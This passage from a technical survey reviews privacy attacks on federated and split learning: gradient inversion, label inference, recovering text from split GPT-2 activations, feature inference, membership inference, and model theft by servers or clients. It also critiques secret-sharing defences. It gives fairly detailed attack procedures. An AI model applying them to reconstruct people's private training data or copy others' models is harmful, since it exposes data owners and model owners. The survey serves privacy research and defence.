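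For small images, that last conclusion is now too optimistic. After T local steps, the server has the weights it sent and those it got back. The difference is the step size times the sum of T gradients, and the client computed all but the first of these at weights the server does not have. An attack that compares this sum with a gradient at the starting weights fits worse as T grows. Newer attacks estimate the path that the weights took. SME, from 2023, picks one point on the straight line between start and finish and matches the gradient there. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) uses a curve instead and averages the gradients at seven points along it. The attack adjusts the shape of the curve and the estimated images together.

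On CIFAR-100, the new attack's rebuilt images had an SSIM of 0.87 after 100 local steps (an error of about 0.002) and 0.78 after 250 steps (about 0.005). A 2020 attack designed for single gradients reached only 0.38 and 0.22, which fits Guo and colleagues' conclusion. But SME had already reached 0.73 and 0.56. On small images of handwritten characters, the new attack's SSIM was 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.89 after 250.

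These tests favoured the attacker in some respects. The client's 100 steps were 20 passes over the same images, so the update contained many gradients for each one. A phone that goes through thousands of photographs once would probably be a harder target. The networks also had only four layers, and the images were at most 32 pixels wide. Reconstruction quality fell when the client's images came from fewer classes.

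Many clients now fine-tune a large existing model instead of training a new one, and send updates for only a small set of added weights. Guo and colleagues could still rebuild CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA images from such updates, but not the larger ImageNet images. In *Breaching the Privacy Promise* (2026), the server attacks vision transformers that clients fine-tune this way, with 16 CIFAR-10 images per client and two to eight local steps. One of the attacks improved as the number of steps rose, so extra local steps are not a dependable defence.

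### Reading labels from gradients

The last layer of a classifier usually gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With the standard loss, the gradient for each score is the predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct class. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the third is correct, the gradients are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7. Only the correct class has a negative gradient, so anyone who receives these numbers for a single example can identify its label.

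*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) uses this kind of leak against clients that keep the final layer to hide their labels, as in U-shaped split learning. The server already has the activations that enter this layer, because it computed them. It builds its own copy of the layer with random weights and calculates the gradient that each possible label would produce. It then guesses the label whose gradient is closest to the one the client returned, and trains its copy on the guessed labels. In the experiments, the attack identified every label correctly.

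The attack works because a layer with random weights gives all classes roughly equal probabilities, so its gradient has one large negative part, which belongs to the label the server is guessing. This lines up with the client's gradient only if the guess is right. The attack assumes that the server knows the number of classes, and that the client trains on one example at a time and holds only one final layer. The published algorithm also compares gradients for the final layer's weights, whereas a client in U-shaped split learning normally needs to return only the gradient for the activations. The perfect accuracy therefore applies to a client that sends more than it has to. Even without those weight gradients, SDAR inferred nearly all the CIFAR-10 labels, but it needs labelled auxiliary images.

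A passive party in vertical federated learning can try to infer labels from the gradients it receives. If the active party only adds up the class scores that the parties send, it returns the same gradient as in the example above. If it runs further layers, the gradient is less direct but can still reveal labels. Suppose a model predicts a disease that 5% of patients have, and early in training gives everyone a probability of 0.05. The error is −0.95 for a patient with the disease and 0.05 for a patient without it. If the remaining layers treat both patients similarly, the first patient's gradient is about 19 times as large and points the opposite way. Attackers can use either the size or the direction, although *LEA* (2026), which compares label-inference attacks, lists both methods as limited to tasks with two classes.

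A passive party can also add a small classifier on top of its own part of the trained model and train the classifier on a few labelled examples. According to *LADSG* (2025), attackers in such tests may have 0.08% of the training labels, which would be 40 labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

It is doubtful that this attack would work on less obvious labels. In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) relabelled the examples so that the labels no longer naturally matched the features. The attacks' accuracy then fell sharply, in some cases to a useless level. Images of the digit 7 look alike even before a model is trained on them, much more than people who will default on a loan do. The earlier successes may therefore owe more to the features than to any leak from training.

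Liu, Xu and colleagues also claim to prove that each successive layer contains more information about the labels. This can't be right for a passive party's own layers, because each layer's only input is the output of the previous one. The proof treats the labels as if the network's last layer produced them, which is true of predictions but not of real labels. The labels probably do become easier to read from each successive layer.

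Liu, Xu and colleagues base their practical advice on experiments in which moving one layer from the passive parties to the active party protected the labels considerably, and moving three made the attacks no better than guessing. But activations from a shallower split are easier to invert, so moving layers can expose the passive parties' data.

### Recovering text from a split language model

A language model's labels are the text it is trained on, so inferring the labels also reconstructs the data. In U-shaped split learning, the client's last layers turn the server's activations into predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word). Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that a server with a copy of those last layers can do the same. The server has a copy if it combines the clients' weights after each round.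 Otherwise, it can often use the last layers of the original public model, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. The model's predictions are sometimes wrong, so this method alone gives the server a version of the text with mistakes.

The client's first layers allow much more accurate recovery. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, studied GPT-2, a small language model with 12 layers, split after the third or sixth. Their attacker only watches the traffic at the split and never receives the labels. It has a copy of the client's layers, which can be the version that anyone can download, and it rebuilds the text in four steps:

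1. It runs 32 public passages through its copy and fits a linear formula that converts activations back into tokens.
2. For each activation that the client sends, it uses the formula to list up to 32 likely tokens.
3. If it also sees the gradients, it replaces half of each list with tokens that the gradient suggests. The gradient at each position depends on the next token, because that is what the model is learning to predict.
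4. It builds the text from left to right, running candidates through its copy and keeping the two partial texts whose activations best match the client's.

Politis and Pappas tested this on 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each, using ten separately trained models.

| Split after layer | Attacker's copy | Tokens recovered from activations | Tokens with gradients added | Whole passages from activations | Whole passages with gradients added |
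|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 97.4% | 98.3% | 43.1% | 55.5% |
| 3 | Client's trained version | 97.8% | 98.7% | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| 6 | Public | 94.2% | 97.4% | 13.7% | 37.8% |
| 6 | Client's trained version | 94.8% | 98.3% | 20.2% | 58.6% |

With the public copy and the split after layer 6, the attacker used the gradients to correct about 55% of the tokens it had got wrong. This raised the share of tokens recovered by only three percentage points but nearly tripled the number of passages recovered perfectly, because a single wrong token makes a passage imperfect. The improvement does come from the gradients, because when Politis and Pappas gave the attacker the gradient of a different passage, it recovered 93.9% of tokens, slightly fewer than with no gradient. When they added heavy noise to the observed gradients, it still recovered 96.8%.

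The figures for whole passages understate how much a human reader would learn. The attacker got the first token wrong almost half the time, because no earlier position has a gradient that helps identify it. In about a third of those cases, the only mistake was a leading space. The figures for activations alone also apply after training, when the client uses the model for predictions and no gradients come back. Politis and Pappas tested only short passages on a small model, so recovery rates might be quite different for long documents and a modern large model.

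### Working backward from predictions

Even if the parties in vertical federated learning hide every activation and gradient, the active party can infer the other parties' features from the finished model and its predictions alone, as Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*.

Their simplest attack is on logistic regression, a model in which each class's score is a weighted sum of the features. For any two classes, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the difference between their scores. In their example, a bank knows that a customer is 25 and has an income of 2,000. A financial technology company knows the customer's deposit, d, and number of online purchases, s. The joint model gives three classes probabilities of 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. The bank fills in its own features and the model's weights,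 and gets two equations:

0.0003·d + 0.01·s = 2.434

−0.0002·d + 0.03·s = −1.511

The solution is a deposit of about 8,012 and 3.05 purchases. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the differences come from rounding.

A model with c classes gives c − 1 equations, so the bank can find up to c − 1 unknown features exactly. A model that only approves or rejects applications has two classes, so the bank can find one feature. If there are more than c − 1 unknown features, the equations have many solutions, and the bank can only estimate the features.

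Decision trees, which sort customers by a series of yes-or-no questions, can reveal a range for a feature even if the bank sees only the predicted class. In an example with five possible paths through a tree, the bank's own data rule out three and the predicted class rules out another. The remaining path requires deposits above 5,000.

Neural networks give equations that are harder to solve. For these models, Luo and colleagues have the bank collect many predictions and train a generator that takes the bank's own features and some random numbers and guesses the missing features. The bank runs each guess through the joint model and adjusts the generator until the resulting predictions match the real ones. The bank doesn't need examples of the other party's data.

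A secure protocol does not stop any of these attacks, because they use only its agreed output. But the attacks require the bank to have the whole model, including the weights for features it never sees. Luo and colleagues argue that the bank needs the model to explain its decisions. If the parties could keep the weights secret, the bank could not write down the equations above.

Some federated schemes avoid sending gradients by having clients share predictions on public data. In one, FedMD, each client trains on its own examples and a public set, then sends the server its class scores (logits) for the public examples. The server sends back the average scores, which the clients use for further training. *Breaching FedMD* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) attacks this scheme on face-recognition data.

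Their server trains its own model on the public photographs, so it has two predictions for each one, its own and the client's. It trains a network to turn such pairs back into photographs. Then it makes up the pair that a private photograph of a chosen person should produce. The client's prediction should be almost certain and the server's less so, because the client, unlike the server, trained on that person's private photographs. The network produces a face from this invented pair.

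With one client, the attack succeeded for 60% to 99.5% of the people targeted, depending on the dataset, and with ten clients for 63.5% to 79%. An attack counted as successful if its result was more similar to the average of that person's private photographs than to the average for anyone else. It produces a typical picture of the person, not an actual training photograph. The public set made the attack easier because it included masked, blurred or younger pictures of the same people. Unrelated public data would make this attack much harder, but *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that a server can still use the logits to copy the client's model.

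### Testing whether a record was in the training set

*DP-FedLoRA* (2025) defines membership inference as distinguishing a client update computed with a given record in the client's dataset from one computed without it.

The basic method works because models usually fit their training examples better than other examples. The attacker runs the record through the model that the client returned and calculates the loss. If the loss is below some threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training set. An attacker who sees only predictions can instead use the model's confidence in the correct answer, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes.

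Choosing the threshold is difficult because some records are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them. FedMIA, one of the attacks that *United We Defend* (2026) uses for testing, solves this by comparing different clients' losses on the same record. Suppose a patient's record has a loss of 0.1 on one hospital's model and between 0.7 and 0.9 on the models of nine other hospitals. The record is evidently not easy to predict, so the first hospital probably trained on it. FedMIA makes this comparison in every round and combines the results.

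In another version, the attacker calculates the gradient for the record and measures how closely the client's update points in the same direction, since training on a record moves the weights along its gradient. This works less well late in training because, as *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) notes, a model that has already learned an example changes little when it trains on it again.

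Researchers often score these attacks by AUC, the probability that the attacker ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means the attacker separates the two groups perfectly.

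## How can one party's part of the model be stolen?

Suppose a hospital and a cloud company train a diagnostic model by split learning and sell access to it. The hospital holds the first layers (the client model) and the company holds the rest (the server model), so neither can make predictions alone. Each therefore has a reason to copy the other's part. Gao and Zhang (2023) point out in *PCAT* that a server with a working copy of the client model could drop the client and keep all the revenue. The hospital, with a copy of the server model, could stop paying the company. A copy also helps with other attacks, such as finding small changes to an image that make the original model misclassify it.

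An attacker can try to copy a model's weights or only the behaviour they produce. Networks with different weights can behave identically, as with the reorderings that Gupta and Raskar counted, so the attacks below aim to copy behaviour. Two measures of their success are accuracy, the share of new examples that the copy classifies correctly, and fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, even when that answer is wrong.

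Sometimes a party gets a copy without any attack, as every client does in ordinary federated learning. Split federated learning combines that method with split learning. Liu and colleagues' survey of split learning describes how clients train their layers in parallel and periodically send them to a federated server, which averages them. This server must be separate from the one that holds the later layers because, as Pasquini and colleagues note, a single server with access to both parts would break the protocol's security.

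The standard way to copy a model is to send it many inputs and train a new model on its outputs. In split learning, the server can't do this to a client that keeps its weights private, because the client chooses the inputs and the server sees only the resulting activations. Being unable to query the client is a serious handicap. In a comparison by Erdoğan and colleagues, an earlier attack needed only 12 to 76 queries to rebuild images as well as UnSplit, their attack that uses none.

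### Guessing the inputs and the weights together

UnSplit assumes an honest-but-curious server that knows the client model's architecture but has no auxiliary data. Erdoğan and colleagues consider this realistic because the researcher who runs the server may also have designed the network. The server creates a copy of the client model, S, with random weights, and a guessed image, x′. It then alternates between two searches:

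1. It keeps the weights of S fixed and adjusts x′ to minimise ‖S(x′) − f(x)‖² + λ·TV(x′), where f(x) is the activations the client sent and TV again favours smooth images.
2. It keeps x′ fixed and adjusts the weights of S to minimise ‖S(x′) − f(x)‖².

The attack repeats both steps until the results settle. Adjusting the image and the weights at the same time often worked badly. The attack took one to five minutes per image on a personal computer.

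Recovering the image and the weights together is difficult because wrong values for both can fit the activations perfectly. Suppose a client model multiplies the brightness of a single pixel by one weight and sends the result, 0.6. The weight could be 2 and the brightness 0.3, or the weight 1 and the brightness 0.6. A second activation of 0.8 doesn't help, because it fits a brightness of 0.4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A convolutional layer leaves fewer possibilities because it applies the same few weights all over the picture, and the preference for smooth images rules out some more. But each added layer brings more unknown weights.

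Erdoğan and colleagues tested how accurately the copy classified new images, for the first six places where the network could be split:

| Images | Original | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 97.45% | 95.69% | 93.75% | 76.27% | 65.27% | 63.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88% | 86.11% | 84.34% | 81.24% | 66.17% | 11.54% | 16.12% |
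| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 58.03% | 54.02% | 55.15% | 43.69% | 46.75% | 18.54% |

All three datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The copies of shallow client models for digits and clothing are nearly as accurate as the originals. For CIFAR-10, the copy is 13 percentage points less accurate than the original even at the first depth. The figures are averages over only five sets of ten images, which may explain why accuracy sometimes rises with depth.

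The depths may also overstate how many convolutional layers the client has. When Gao and Zhang compared the two attacks on MNIST, they matched the first and second blocks of their network with UnSplit's results at depths three and six. Each block consists of a convolution, a ReLU and a pooling step, which shrinks the picture. So Erdoğan and colleagues probably counted each step as a layer, and UnSplit already does badly against a client with two convolutional layers.

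### Training a replacement client

PCAT, short for pseudo-client attack, doesn't require the server to know the client's architecture. The server does need a small set of labelled examples for the same task, between 0.1% and 5% of the size of the client's private set. As in the later attack SDAR, the server uses its own images to train an imitation client, S, that works well with the real server model, g.

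PCAT trains S while g is still learning. Each training step works as follows:

1. The client sends its activations and labels as usual.
2. The server picks images with the same labels from its own set and runs them through S and then g.
3. It adjusts S to lower the loss on these images, without changing g.
4. It updates g using only the client's activations and labels, and returns the correct gradient to the client.

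As with FORA and SDAR, the client can't detect the attack from its gradients.

The stolen model is more accurate when the server trains S alongside g instead of waiting until g is finished. With a single example of each MNIST digit, a complete model that the server trained by itself was 51.33% accurate. Training S against the finished g gave 83.05%, and training it alongside g gave 90.7%. The original model, trained on 60,000 examples, reached 99.18%. Gao and Zhang explain that the successive versions of g guide S towards the real client's activations. This is plausible, since many different client models could get ten images right with the final g, but fewer could also do so with every earlier version. The earliest versions are less useful. In a similar test, skipping the first 100 batches raised accuracy from 89.57% to 91.05%.

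The attack also works on harder tasks. When the client held one block of layers and the server had 0.1% to 1% as many images as the client, the copy was 0.20 percentage points less accurate than the original on MNIST, 2.10 on CIFAR-10 and 1.33 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With two blocks and 1% to 5% as many images, the gaps on the same three datasets were 1.09, 4.78 and 3.49 points. With four blocks on Tiny ImageNet, the gap was about 10 points.

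The server uses the client's activations to train g, as the protocol requires, but it trains S to copy the client's behaviour using only its own images. It can use the client's labels to pick matching images, but doesn't have to. Without the matching, the gap grew from 1.09 to 1.95 points on MNIST and from 6.01 to 9.06 points in a test on CIFAR-10. Hiding the activations therefore doesn't stop PCAT if the server still gets a working g whose weights it can read. Adding noise to the activations didn't stop the attack either.

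The server's examples need not cover every class. With no examples of the digit 3, the copy still recognised 94.95% of 3s, compared with 99.11% for the original. This is possible because the server model already maps certain activations to "3", and S can learn to detect the relevant strokes from other digits. For deer in CIFAR-10, the copy recognised 70.2%, compared with 95.2% for the original. A copy with a more complex architecture than the client's reached 97.13% accuracy on MNIST, almost matching the 97.17% of a copy with the same architecture, but a simpler one reached only 73.60%. A server that doesn't know the client's architecture should therefore choose a complex one.

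In most of these experiments, the server had images from the client's own training set, which a real server would rarely have. In one test, the server used 20 CIFAR-10 images per class from outside that set, and its copy was 82.77% accurate, compared with 93.2% for the original. A copy made with 50 images per class from the training set reached 91.10%. Part of that difference comes from the number of images, so it is unclear how much using the client's own images helped. Accuracy also fell when some or all of the server's images came from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10.

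In U-shaped split learning, the server trains a replacement for the client's last layers as well. With 25 labelled images per digit, the model was 96.98% accurate. The client's labels are secret here, so the server can't match them, and it needs more examples for harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, the model was 36.31% accurate with 10 images per class and 93.28% accurate with 250.

### Using the copy to recover inputs and labels

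Once the server has S, it can also rebuild the client's images. A decoder trained on S, as in FORA, gives a rough picture. The server then adjusts the pixels until S produces nearly the same activations as the client. Gao and Zhang's rebuilt images were clearer than UnSplit's and included recognisable examples of a class missing from the server's data.

The replacement last layers also let the server infer labels. It runs the client's activations through g and these layers, and takes the predictions as the labels. Gao and Zhang compared PCAT with UnSplit's label attack, which had identified every label when the client kept one final layer. When the client kept two, UnSplit's accuracy fell to 9.1% on MNIST and 8.1% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. PCAT reached 96.58% on MNIST with 5 labelled images per class, and 92.57% on CIFAR-10 with 100.

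PCAT's success at inferring labels depends on the network. Zhu and colleagues ran it against clients that held 9 to 15 layers of a 20-layer network. In one setting, its average accuracy was between 16% and 42%, far below SDAR's. PCAT's results had a standard deviation of up to 46 percentage points across five runs, so it sometimes worked well and sometimes failed.

### When the client's layers are already public

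With a large language model, the server often has a close copy of the client's layers from the start, which made the client's training text so easy to recover. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) point out in *From Prompts to Responses* that a company that supplied those layers can also use its originals after training to approximate the model's responses to a customer's prompts.

*Gradient Mirage* (2026) calls this semi-white-box access, meaning that the server knows the architecture and the original weights but not the changes from fine-tuning. Only those changes are left to steal, and they could be valuable if they contain, say, what a bank has learned about fraud. The tests above started with untrained client models, so they don't show how easily a server could copy fine-tuning changes.

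The server may face the larger commercial risk. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) lists intellectual property protection as one advantage of splitting a language model, because most of the parameters stay with the owner. A client might still be able to copy them.

### Clients that copy the server model

A client in split federated learning knows the weights of its own layers, so it only has to copy the server's layers to get the complete model. In *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) assume that the client also knows the server model's architecture but never receives predictions. They exclude predictions because existing attacks that use them copied the server model very successfully.

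The client can still query the server model through its gradients. It sends activations with any label it likes, and the server returns the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. If the server model were just the weighted sum 3a + 5b, the gradients for a and b would be in the ratio 3 to 5, which reveals the weights up to a common factor. This direct method doesn't go far. With two layers and a ReLU between them, gradients leave the signs of some weights unknown, and a deeper network is harder still. Li and colleagues therefore use the gradients to help train an imitation of the server's layers, in five variants:

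- **Craft-ME** starts with random images and a label for each. It uses the server's gradients to change each image until the server model assigns it that label with a low loss. It then trains the imitation on these artificial images.
- **GAN-ME** trains a generator to produce such images, which gives the client an unlimited supply.
- **GM-ME** uses real images of a similar kind, such as CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 model. It asks for the gradient of each image under different labels and trains the imitation to produce the same gradients.
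- **Train-ME** uses some of the real training data. It keeps the client's layers and trains new later layers on these examples in the ordinary way, with no gradient queries.
- **SoftTrain-ME** adds gradients for the wrong labels to Train-ME. It uses them to estimate how strongly each image resembles the other classes, and trains the imitation on these estimates as well.

The main tests used VGG-11, an 11-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The original model was 91.89% accurate. In the fine-tuning tests, where the server model barely changed, the first three attack variants could use up to 100,000 gradient queries. The last two had 1,000 training images in those tests and 5,000 in training from scratch.

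| Variant | Fine-tuning, 2 server layers | Fine-tuning, 5 server layers | Fine-tuning, 8 server layers | From scratch, 5 server layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 91.64% | 83.46% | 35.48% | 35.58% |
| GAN-ME | 91.86% | 84.93% | 18.82% | 40.03% |
| GM-ME | 92.02% | 80.28% | 12.45% | 12.13% |
| Train-ME | 92.05% | 90.82% | 70.28% | 89.86% |
| SoftTrain-ME | 91.99% | 90.48% | 71.32% | 87.02% |

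Li and colleagues emphasise that their attack achieves over 90% accuracy with five layers on the server. The best result came from Train-ME, which does not query gradients, although they present the 90% figure as an example of what malicious clients can do by querying them. SoftTrain-ME, which does query gradients, was slightly less accurate. The variants without training data reached 80% to 85%.

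Train-ME works because the client's layers already do much of the classifying. A complete model trained from scratch on the same 1,000 images was only 49.64% accurate. Train-ME arguably replaces the server model rather than copying it, although the replacement and the original gave the same answer on 94.84% of images. Withholding gradients can't prevent the attack, since any client with enough labelled data and a good set of early layers can train the rest.

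More difficult tasks seem to protect the server model better. Train-ME's copy scored more than 20 percentage points below the original on CIFAR-100, and about 10 points below it on ImageNet even with only two server layers. The attack also works less well when the client's data lack variety. With five server layers, 1,000 images from only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes gave 79.30%, and images from one class gave 46.75%.

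### Copying a server model that is still changing

Gradient queries worked badly in training from scratch because the server model kept changing, so the gradients the client had collected no longer matched it. *EMGAN*, a 2024 follow-up by Li, Chen and colleagues, largely solved this problem. Its client trains the imitation from the first step instead of waiting until the end. The client also alternates between ten image generators, because a single one tends to produce nearly identical images, and mixes generated images with each other or with real ones.

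EMGAN's copy of five server layers, made without any training data, was 81.25% accurate, compared with 45.45% for GAN-ME's copy and about 89% for the original. Most of the improvement came from starting early, which alone raised accuracy to 74.06%. PCAT similarly benefits from following the other half of the model throughout training. With 50 real images, EMGAN reached 83.65% and Train-ME 71.71%.

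These attacks might be detectable because training the server model on artificial images or wrong labels lowers its accuracy. Li and colleagues found a drop of two to three percentage points in the earlier attacks. The artificial images also tend to have an unusually low loss, so the server can refuse to return gradients for them. This defense cut the accuracy of EMGAN without data to 38%, but it doesn't work when honest clients have little data, because their losses are then similar to the attacker's.

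Moving the split can't protect both parties. Giving the server more layers makes its model harder to copy, but it leaves the client with fewer layers, which makes the client's activations easier to turn back into images. In the EMGAN tests, the client held six of the 11 layers, the fewest that kept the error of rebuilt CIFAR-10 images above 0.025. At that split, the attack still copied the server model with over 80% accuracy. The evidence comes from small image classifiers, and Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had deployed split federated learning.

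### What each attack uses

A defence has to hide something the attack needs. Hiding activations from the server would stop UnSplit but not PCAT, which needs the server's own weights. Train-ME would fail only if the client had to run its own layers without being able to read their weights, or had too little labelled data to train the rest.

| Attack | Who copies what | Messages it uses | What else it needs |
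|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit (Erdoğan and colleagues) | Server copies the client model | Activations | The client model's architecture |
| PCAT (Gao and Zhang) | Server copies the client model | None, though the client's labels help | Readable server weights, preferably throughout training, and labelled examples |
| Reuse of public layers (Gu and colleagues) | Server approximates the client's fine-tuned layers | None | The original pre-trained weights |
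| Craft-ME and GAN-ME (Li and colleagues) | Client copies the server model | Gradients for artificial images | The client model's weights |
| GM-ME (Li and colleagues) | Client copies the server model | Gradients for real images under different labels | The client model's weights, the server model's architecture and similar images |
| Train-ME (Li and colleagues) | Client replaces the server model | None | The client model's weights and labelled training examples |
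| SoftTrain-ME (Li and colleagues) | Client copies the server model | Gradients for correct and wrong labels | The client model's weights and labelled training examples |
| EMGAN (Li and colleagues) | Client copies the server model | Gradients for artificial or mixed images throughout training | The client model's weights, and optionally a few labelled examples |

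## Can a server train on a client's output without seeing it?

UnSplit, FORA and SDAR all need the activations that a client sends. A client can hide these by masking or encrypting them, and the server can still help with training by calculating on values it can't read. Some designs use secret sharing between two servers, and others use homomorphic encryption with a single server. All are much slower than ordinary split learning, and several reveal more than their designers intended.

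### Comparing numbers that neither server knows

Two servers can compute a fully connected layer, except for its ReLU, by adding and multiplying shared values with the methods described earlier. To apply the ReLU, they must replace each negative value with 0 without either server learning which values are negative. Function secret sharing lets them do this with few messages.

The client adds a random mask, α, to an activation and gives the same masked number to both servers. The activation is negative exactly when the masked number is smaller than α. So the servers need to evaluate a function that tests whether the masked number is smaller than α, without learning α. Each server receives a key for this function and uses it to compute a result. One key alone reveals nothing about α, but the two results add up to 1 if the masked number is smaller than α and 0 if it isn't.

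*Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024) describes the calculation as a walk down a tree, with one level for each binary digit of the masked number. For example, if numbers run from 0 to 7 and α is 5, the tree has three levels and the digits to match are 101. At each level, each server updates a random-looking state and a single bit. The two servers' bits differ as long as the digits of the masked number match those of α. At the first mismatch, a correction built into the keys makes the servers' states and bits identical, and they stay that way for the rest of the walk. The final bits therefore differ only if the masked number equals α.

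To compare two numbers instead of testing whether they are equal, the servers also produce a label at every level. The labels add up to 1 if, at the first digit where α and the masked number differ, α has a 1 and the masked number has a 0. For example, suppose α is 101. An activation of −2 becomes 3, or 011, which has a 0 at the first digit where α has a 1, so the ReLU outputs 0. An activation of 1 becomes 6, or 110, which first differs from α at the second digit. There α has a 0 and the masked number has a 1, so the ReLU keeps the activation. An activation of 4 would become 9, which wraps round to 1 and wrongly looks negative. This rarely happens with a much larger range of numbers.

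Whoever makes the keys must know α, so neither server can make them. The client could, or a separate dealer that everyone trusts. Khan and colleagues leave this step out of their published algorithms and say only that it happens "on the server-side". That would defeat the purpose if it meant one of the two servers.

### One batch through two servers

In *Make Split, not Hijack*, the client holds two convolutional layers of a small network for recognising digits, and the servers hold two fully connected layers. They train on a batch of 128 images as follows:

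1. The client runs the images through its layers, masks the activations and sends the masked numbers to both servers.
2. The servers, which have shares of the remaining weights, multiply with Beaver's triples and apply each ReLU with their function keys.
3. They calculate the loss using the labels, which the client has to give them, and combine their shares of the output to get the predictions.
4. They work backward on shares and update their shares of the weights. Each sends the client its share of the gradient at the cut. The client adds the two and updates its own layers as usual.

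*Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) extended this to U-shaped split learning. In its protocol, SplitHappens, the servers send their shares of the last output to the client, which adds them, runs the final layer, computes the loss and starts the backward pass.

| Information | Who sees it in *Make Split, not Hijack* | Who sees it in SplitHappens |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the first cut | Client | Client |
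| Labels | Client and both servers | Client |
| Predictions | Both servers | Client |
| Gradient at the first cut | Client | Client |
| Weights of the servers' layers | Neither server | Neither server |

The table assumes that the client in SplitHappens also protects the gradient it sends back. A server that could read this gradient might infer the labels from it, as UnSplit does. Khan and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the client protects it. In their description of training, the client sends shares of the loss but then "sends the values" of the gradients, while in their security proof it masks the gradients first.

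### What the protection costs

Khan and colleagues compared both protocols with AriaNN, an earlier system in which two servers compute the whole network on shares. Each test made ten passes over the training data. These are the results for the smaller of their two networks:

| Protocol | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped split learning, unprotected | 99.30% in 1.4 minutes | 89.65% in 1.5 minutes | 65.79% in 1.2 minutes |
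| AriaNN | 97.01% in 1,191 minutes | 74.44% in 1,815 minutes | 65.57% in 2,234 minutes |
| *Make Split, not Hijack* | 97.09% in 161 minutes | 77.29% in 355 minutes | 45.46% in 450 minutes |
| SplitHappens | 97.21% in 171 minutes | 79.23% in 362 minutes | 45.78% in 570 minutes |

Across both networks, SplitHappens was three to seven times faster than AriaNN, because the client runs the convolutional layers without cryptography. It was still about 120 to 1,000 times slower than unprotected training. Khan and colleagues appear to have run everything on one desktop computer, so the times probably include no network delay. Two servers in different places would have to wait for each other's messages at every layer.

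The loss of 20 percentage points on CIFAR is hard to explain. Khan and colleagues attribute it to the more complex dataset, but AriaNN protects more of the network and lost only half a point on CIFAR, so function secret sharing alone can't be the cause. Something may go wrong when the client's ordinary layers train together with the servers' shared ones. AriaNN's results are also erratic, since it lost 15 points on Fashion-MNIST, an easier task.

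For MNIST, SplitHappens sent 1.4 GB during training, compared with 0.7 GB for unprotected U-shaped learning and 3.9 GB for AriaNN. According to *Make Split, not Hijack*, such figures exclude the keys and other material that the servers need beforehand. This material came to 0.12 MB per batch in that protocol and 10.57 MB in AriaNN, or about 0.6 GB and 49 GB over the 4,680 batches of a full training run. Splitting the network therefore saves much more traffic when this material is counted.

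### Does the security argument hold?

The proofs for SplitHappens consider one honest-but-curious server. To show that it can't infer labels, Khan and colleagues imagine a game in which the server picks a number between 0 and 1, and the client picks another and adds a much larger mask to it. The masked number is always the larger of the two, so the server can't tell how the original numbers compare. Khan and colleagues conclude that the server can't use masked gradients.

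But a server can do more than compare sizes. Suppose the client masks activations of 0.2 and 0.7 by adding 1,000 to each. Both results are far above 1, as the argument requires, but the server can subtract one from the other and learn that the second activation is larger by 0.5. A standard proof would show that the messages the server receives look the same whatever the activations and labels are, as B's share did in the example with numbers modulo 97. Function secret sharing can provide this if each mask is equally likely to be any number in the range. A masked number can then wrap round and be smaller than the original. So the protocol may well be secure, but the argument about sizes doesn't prove it.

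The client also needs a fresh mask for every number, just as the servers can use each multiplication triple only once. *Split Happens* uses the same symbol, α, for the mask on the activations and the mask on the gradients, and no step in its algorithm draws a new one. If one mask covered both, a server could cancel the mask by subtracting a masked gradient from a masked activation. Gradients are usually tiny, so the result would be close to the activation.

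This is probably loose notation. Khan and colleagues built on AriaNN's software and counted the preparation traffic per batch, which suggests that each batch gets new keys and therefore new masks. In *Make Split, not Hijack*, they also show pictures of masked activations that are unrecognisable, which would be unlikely if the client had added the same number to every entry. Their code is public, so someone could check.

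*Make Split, not Hijack* also contains a proof of security against feature-space hijacking, but the proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, which a hijacking server by definition does not. Its main step is that one key doesn't reveal the function it belongs to. A better reason to expect the attack to fail is that the hijacker needs the client's activations to train its discriminator, and masking hides them. But masking doesn't stop a server from sending the client a false share of the gradient.

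Khan and colleagues claim that SplitHappens also defeats FORA and PCAT because neither server sees the activations. This is a good reason to think FORA fails, since it trains its substitute to match those activations. PCAT doesn't need the activations, but it does need the server model's weights, and each server has only a share of those. The protection against PCAT ends if either server obtains the whole trained model, for example to offer faster predictions. Gao and Zhang found that PCAT still works, though less accurately, on a finished server model.

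Khan and colleagues don't specify what should happen to the shares after training. They tested SplitHappens only for accuracy, time and traffic, and didn't run any of these attacks against it.

### BlindFL: two companies without outside servers

Two companies that want to train a model together may not have two independent servers to rely on. *BlindFL* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2022) is a system for vertical federated learning in which the two companies hold the shares themselves. Party A has only features, while party B has features and the labels. Neither party knows its own first-layer weights, because each weight is the sum of two shares, one held by each party.

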